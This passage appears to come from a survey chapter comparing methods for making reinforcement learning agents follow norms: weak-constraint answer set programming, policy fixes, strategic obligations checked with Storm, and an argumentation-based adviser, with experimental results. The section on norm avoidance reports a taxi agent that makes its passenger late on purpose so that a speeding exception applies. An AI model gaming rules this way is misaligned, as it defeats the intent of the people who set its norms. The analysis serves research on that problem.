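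- **A weak constraint** allows the combination at a cost. It has a weight and a level. The solver minimizes the total weight at the highest level first, and uses lower levels only to break ties.

A designer can therefore trade norms off through their weights or rank them strictly through their levels.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* applies this to the puzzles of deontic logic. Its hard constraints exclude answer sets in which the same action is obligatory and forbidden, the agent leaves an obligatory action undone, or the agent does something forbidden. A norm is a weak constraint with a cost for leaving the obligation out of the answer set. Applied to the courier firm, the method gives two weak constraints:

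- a cost of 1 if O(keep_intact) is missing
- a cost of 1 if the driver doesn't keep the parcel intact and O(report) is missing

| What the driver does | Duties in the answer set | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the parcel intact | O(keep_intact) | 0 |
| Damages it and reports the damage | O(report) | 1 |
| Damages it and reports nothing | none | 2 |

The second duty still makes a difference after the first violation, as it should. But once the driver has damaged the parcel, the duty to keep it intact disappears from the answer set, because the hard constraints exclude unfulfilled duties. Only the cost shows that he violated that duty. Input/output logic with constraints has the same drawback.

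The method also gives sensible results for other puzzles. In Ross's case, the program derives a duty to mail the letter but no duty to burn it. In Plato's case, the duty to help the child has level 3 and the duty to meet the friend has level 2. A hard constraint rules out doing both, so the only optimal answer set contains the duty to help. Weights can also make three small duties together as important as one large one, which the superiority relation of defeasible deontic logic cannot do. Of the puzzles about conditional duties, the paper works through only the fence regulations, not Chisholm's sentences.

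In a Pac-Man test, an answer set solver replaced the supervisor's theorem prover for run-time filtering. The vegan Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the original supervisor, but this difference could be due to chance. The vegetarian Pac-Man ate one protected ghost in 1,000 games, compared with none in 1,000 under the original supervisor. The average running time for the vegan Pac-Man fell from about 10 seconds to 7.

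A third norm base required Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating a ghost. Pac-Man ate two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games. The results don't include how often it then stopped, so they provide little evidence about duties that arise after a violation.

### Repairing a trained policy

In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) use answer set programming to plan several moves ahead. They imagine a self-driving car that obeys all the traffic rules it learned in training but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Its operator wants to add a norm against this without taking the car off the road. They propose a policy fix, a change to the trained policy that minimizes further violations and otherwise departs from it as little as possible.

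The planner needs the trained policy's ranking of the actions in each state, the norms with a penalty for each violation, and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. In principle, finding a policy fix takes three steps:

1. For each candidate policy, find the highest total penalty that could result, whatever the environment does.
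2. Keep the candidates for which this worst case is lowest.
3. Of these, choose the one that stays closest to the trained policy's ranking.

The fix is strict if the worst-case penalty is zero. Because the full search would take far too long, the program plans only a fixed number of moves ahead. After the agent makes the first move or two, the program plans again from the new situation.

Adam and Eiter illustrate this with a game called Gardener. The agent has to cross a grid to a target as quickly as possible, and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. After training the agent, they add a norm against killing. Plants stay where they are, so the program can step through a plan to check whether the agent would kill one. Frogs move in one of four directions at every step, so a single frog has up to 256 possible paths during a plan of four moves. A safe plan has to work for all of them,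 so the program looks for a path on which the agent would kill the frog and accepts the plan only if there is none.

A strict fix can stop the agent from ever reaching the target, since a nearby frog might always move into its path. Adam and Eiter's experiments used a version that maximizes reward minus penalties, which keeps the agent moving but no longer guarantees that it complies.

The following results are averages for grids of 100 by 100 cells with 250 plants and 250 frogs. The planner considered only cells within a radius of three around the agent.

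| Moves planned ahead | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Computing time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained policy) | 4.00 | 2.80 | 47 ms |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 284 ms |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 469 ms |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1,438 ms |

Planning four moves ahead instead of one roughly halved the number of plants killed. Planning six moves ahead gave little further improvement and took three times as long. With a radius of five, six-move plans took 6.5 seconds per move, after nearly a minute of preparation, and saved no more plants or frogs.

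The Pac-Man results compare more directly with run-time filtering, because planning one move ahead amounts to what the normative supervisor does. Without norms, the hungry Pac-Man ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81% of its games in a maze of 28 by 27 cells with four ghosts. The next table shows its results under the vegan norm with a radius of five.

| Moves planned ahead | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
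|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 88% |

Looking further ahead improved both compliance and play. The program also stayed fast enough for the game, averaging at most 54 milliseconds per plan.

Policy repair can also be applied to policies that were not learned. Adam and Eiter repaired the standard rule by which a network router with a full cache discards the least recently used item. They added two norms, which forbid the router to keep news for more than 10 time steps or to delete government content less than 20 steps old. Across five simulated scenarios, violations of the first norm fell from 5,290 to 370 and those of the second from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where more government content arrived than the cache could hold.

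None of these tests includes a contrary-to-duty obligation. Adam and Eiter treat every norm as a maintenance norm, a condition that must hold at every step. Their planner responds to violations only by trying to prevent more of the same kind. After a courier drops a parcel, a policy fix would make him more careful with the others but give him no reason to report the damage. The weak constraint for reporting could be added to the planner's program, since both use the same language, but Adam and Eiter did not try this.

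In a related study, *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, Schmitt (2025) used answer set planning to guide an agent while it learned to cross a slippery frozen lake. One norm forbade the agent to share a cell with a second figure on the ice. If it did so anyway, it had to move straight on. The agent learned fixed norms successfully but had considerable difficulty with changing norms and contrary-to-duty obligations. This may be partly because the planning model treated every move as certain to succeed and contained no information about how the other figure moved.

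Adam and Eiter's agents store their Q-values in a table. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extends policy fixes to deep reinforcement learning by integrating them into the neural network's policy. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this version still needs an abstract model of the environment and covers only maintenance obligations.

### Checking a policy against its obligations

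*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a logic of agency, which describes what agents bring about through their choices. An agent "sees to it that" A is true if its action guarantees A, whatever happens afterwards. It ought to see to it that A is true if every available action with the highest expected reward guarantees A.

This definition covers only the current choice, but a trained agent follows a policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add strategic obligations, an idea from the philosopher John Horty. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if A is true in every history that can result from an optimal policy.

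Their main example is a drone that carries medical material to a hospital in high wind. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The shortest route passes over a playground, which the designer wants the drone to avoid. No policy can guarantee this, so the obligation is to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%.

To check an obligation, the program needs the complete Markov decision process, with its rewards and transition probabilities:

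1. It calculates the optimal policy.
2. It deletes every action that this policy doesn't take.
3. It passes what is left to Storm, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in random systems, and tests whether the required statement is true.

The program answers yes or no. The definition requires every optimal policy to guarantee the result, but the program picks only one to check, so a "yes" is fully reliable only when there is a single optimal policy. The method can handle fairly large problems. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, and each obligation they report took 20 to 25 seconds to check.

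### Updating the policy

The drone's optimal policy fails the check because it almost never avoids the playground. A second program then adjusts the probability of each action in each state. While the chance of avoiding the playground is below 75%, the program changes the policy in the direction that raises this chance fastest. Above 75%, it switches to the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

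The original policy had an expected reward of 142. The updated one reached almost 120, and its probability of avoiding the playground fluctuated around 75%. A designer should therefore run a final check before using the policy, in case the last update left it just below the threshold. Averaging the two directions at every step made the drone almost always avoid the playground, but its expected reward dropped below 110.

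In a further test, the agent had to discover the rewards by exploring while a shield blocked actions that would break its obligation. With the shield alone, it learned a policy that would have complied less than 20% of the time once the shield was removed. Neufeld found the same problem in agents trained with a supervisor that blocked forbidden actions. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also updated the policy towards compliance, the probability of compliance without the shield rose to about the required 75%.

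Another variant allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it also visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The best policy that included the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40, so the program selected a policy that avoided the playground instead. The checkpoint policy did badly because it depended only on the drone's position, so the drone could not change its route after the inspection. An automaton like those in restraining bolts would fix this by recording whether the inspection had happened.

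### What the drone should do after a gust

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also check a contrary-to-duty obligation. They put a high reward on the checkpoint, so that the drone ought to move there with a probability of at least 70%. If it ends up further north, towards the playground, it ought to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 60% and try again. They check this second duty by placing the drone in the northern cell and testing whether its optimal policy from there guarantees the return. The same procedure works for other norms by finding the states that a violation leads to and checking the second duty from each.

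Because the check starts after the violation, the second duty doesn't become redundant the way it does in a single temporal formula. But the check doesn't change the policy, and the program that updates policies handles only safety properties, such as never entering a certain cell, so it cannot yet teach a drone to make amends.

The example is also an odd violation, because on a strict reading the drone breaks no duty. Its duty is to have a 70% chance of reaching the checkpoint, and it fulfils this duty by choosing the right move, even if the wind then carries it north.

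### Duties derived from reward

This logic derives an agent's duties from its rewards, which can give strange results. A drone rewarded only for speed ought to fly over the playground, because its best policy almost always does. An agent that follows its only optimal policy can never violate a strategic obligation, even if that policy harms people.

The check is therefore best understood as a test of whether the designer's rewards produce the duties the designer had in mind. This is useful because designers often get rewards wrong. But when the rewards fail the test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave them alone and change the policy. By their definition, the updated drone still has no duty to avoid the playground, and it now falls short of its duty to cross it. The norm that guided the update came from the designer, so the logic provides no reason why the drone should obey it.

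The definition also brings back parts of standard deontic logic, with optimal policies in place of ideal worlds. Any policy that guarantees that I mail a letter also guarantees that I mail it or burn it, so Ross's puzzle returns. An agent also cannot have two conflicting duties, since an optimal policy cannot guarantee both a statement and its negation. The logic handles contrary-to-duty obligations in the same way as the temporal logics of the 1980s, so it works for a drone that has gone off course but not for Forrester's gentle murder.

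### Arguments about whether a norm applies

So far, a single designer has decided which norms and exceptions apply to an agent. In practice, a taxi company, its customers and the police may disagree about these. Alcaraz gives each stakeholder an "avatar", a small model of the facts they consider relevant and the arguments they would make. An adviser combines the arguments to decide whether a norm applies.

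It does so with abstract argumentation, which ignores the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which others. The adviser first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, and rejects the arguments that these attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and continues until nothing changes. The norm itself is one of the arguments. Take a ban on stopping on the road:

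| Argument | Put forward by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping on the road is forbidden | both | nothing |
| The vehicle is a taxi | taxi company | the ban |
| The taxi is not in service | taxi company | "the vehicle is a taxi" |
| There is a parking space nearby | police | "the vehicle is a taxi" |

Suppose a taxi in service stops on the road next to an almost empty car park. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the adviser accepts it and rejects the argument that the vehicle is a taxi. The rejected argument was the only one attacking the ban, so the ban applies and the taxi has violated it. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If that doesn't settle whether the norm applies, the adviser treats it as not applying.

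During training, the adviser evaluates each state the agent reaches and returns a penalty of −1 for every norm violated. The agent learns from this penalty as in Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning, and avoiding violations takes priority over its task. The agent no longer needs the avatars after training, so the stakeholders can keep their models private. An investigator could reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms applied.

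Someone still has to supply the arguments. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour and represents them as a graph of arguments.

Alcaraz tested the adviser on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. After two million training steps it scored 77 points, and the maximum without a violation is 79. It lost the other two because it could not observe exactly when its working day began. In another version, an operator sometimes cancelled the exception to the speed limit, and the taxi adapted.

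In a third version, the taxi could shorten its route by driving across a piece of pavement. A taxi with strict lexicographic order avoided the shortcut, while a taxi allowed a tolerance of one violation took it. Alcaraz judged the trained behaviour by watching a separate run, so these tests show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

None of the three norms is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The design should be able to handle one, because the penalty counts violated norms, as Schiehl's penalty did. But the adviser checks only the state the agent has reached, so a duty to report earlier damage would work only if that state included a record of the damage.

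### Agents that keep norms from applying

The taxi also learned to get around the speed limit. The taxi company's avatar argues that a taxi may speed if it is late, an exception meant to help customers who are running late. A taxi counts as late if it has a passenger in the evening. In one version of the game, the taxi loses no points for time spent without a passenger. The trained taxi therefore waited until evening to pick up its passenger, which made the passenger late, and then drove fast. It committed no violation and earned the maximum of 140.5 points, which is 45 for the pickup plus 100 for the delivery, minus 4.5 for nine fast steps at half a point each. Nine slow steps would have lost it 9 points.

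This is norm avoidance, and counting violations cannot reveal it because none occur. The deep Q-network that often did not reach its deadline for eating a ghost may have done something similar.

The designer could word the exception more carefully, for example by excluding delays that the taxi itself caused. Alcaraz doubts that this is enough, because conceptual errors have often gone unnoticed in computer science. The new wording would also require a record of whether the taxi caused the delay.

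A general ban on keeping norms from applying would also rule out legitimate behaviour. A merchant that stays out of dangerous areas never has to negotiate with bandits, and its norms are designed to produce that result. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when an earlier duty is violated, so the agent avoids it by obeying the earlier duty. The taxi instead brought about the condition for an exception in order to escape a ban. Alcaraz therefore tests remedies in small environments that differ in whether the agent or something else lifts the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has another legitimate reason to enter the state that lifts the norm.

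### The three designs compared

| | Policy fixes | Logic of agency | Argumentation-based adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model required | Possible results of each action, without probabilities | All transition probabilities; the agent can discover the rewards | None of the environment, but labels for states and the stakeholders' arguments |
| Norms covered | Conditions that must hold at every step | Limits on the probability of events; policy updates only for safety properties | Obligations and prohibitions, with exceptions and exceptions to those |
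| Contrary-to-duty obligations | Not tested | Checked from the state after the violation, but not taught | Not tested |
| Guarantees | A strict fix prevents violations for the planned moves if the model is correct; the version tested has no such guarantee | A correct answer about a given policy if the model is correct | None |
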